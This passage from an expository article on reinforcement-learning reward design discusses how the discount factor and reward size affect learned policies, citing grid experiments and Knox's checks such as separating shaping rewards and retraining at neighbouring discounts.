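C is the expected number of accepting states that a run visits before it is certain to fail. F is the expected number of non-accepting states that a run visits before it is certain to succeed, and N is the expected number of steps between accepting states from then on. In a grid where C and F are about 10 and N is 1, this gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95.

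With some rewards of this type, these values seem to give failed runs too high a return. A run that receives 0.1 ten times before it fails can have a return of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65, which may be more than that of a policy that succeeds half the time. In the experiments, Shao used rewards that start at zero and grow with each visit to an accepting state, which reduces the failed run's return to about 0.37.

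Shao varied U and γ on this grid, starting from U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. Raising U to 0.5 or lowering γ to 0.9 kept the agent from learning the optimal policy, while lowering U to 0.01 or raising γ to 0.995 did not. A designer who is unsure can therefore choose a smaller reward and a higher discount factor, at least within this range.

Full caution requires a very long horizon, however. If the designer knows only that there are 64 states and that every possible move has a probability of at least one third, the general bounds require a γ of about 0.99992, an effective horizon of about 12,500 steps. The proof also doesn't cover continuous states such as joint angles. A logical statement can require a robot never to fall, but it can't easily express how much comfort to trade for speed.

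### Checks a designer can run

Knox introduces reward design with "There are no best practices! (Well, not yet.)" Several simple checks would still catch many of the failures described so far.

The easiest remedy is to state gamma and the length of a time step next to the reward, and to say whether gamma is part of the task or of the algorithm. This advice rests on arithmetic and on how often publications omit these numbers, not on a comparison of designers who follow it with designers who don't.

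Knox also advises writing the task reward first and keeping any shaping in a separate function, which allows each to have its own discount. During training, the designer plots the return from each. If the shaped return rises while the task return falls, the agent is exploiting the shaping. This is also only advice, but there is indirect evidence that the plot is useful, since plotting reward and task performance together would have exposed the failure of Knox and Stone's mountain-car agents at γ = 1.

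Before training, a designer can compute the values of γ at which the ranking of two outcomes reverses. The designer lists pairs of outcomes whose correct ranking is obvious, such as parking and crashing, then writes each outcome's return as a function of γ and finds where the two returns cross. This requires no experiments, but it covers only the trade-offs the designer thinks of.

Knox extends the comparison to gambles. Suppose a successful drive is worth 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. Without discounting, driving has a higher expected return than parking if fewer than one drive in six ends in a crash. Knox converts such crash rates into kilometers per collision and compares them with the records of human drivers, including drunk ones. If success comes after 200 steps and a crash after 100, discounting at γ = 0.99 lowers the acceptable crash rate to about one in 15. Knox and colleagues have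 tested both kinds of comparison on the published driving rewards discussed earlier, but without discounting.

The most direct check is to retrain at neighboring discounts and score the resulting policies by the task metric. Halving and doubling the effective horizon is a reasonable start, so a reward tuned at 0.99 would get additional runs at 0.98 and 0.995. If the score drops, the designer can compare the old and new policies' returns at the new discount. If the new policy has a higher return but a worse score, the reward favors different behavior at that discount. If its return is lower too, the learner has failed to find a policy as good as the old one by the reward's own measure, though the reward may also favor different behavior.

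Retraining has the most experimental support. Booth and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both used it to show that rewards depended on gamma, and Dierkes and colleagues went further with their joint search. But these were research experiments on simulated tasks, and they didn't test whether a few extra runs are enough to catch a fragile reward before someone reuses it.
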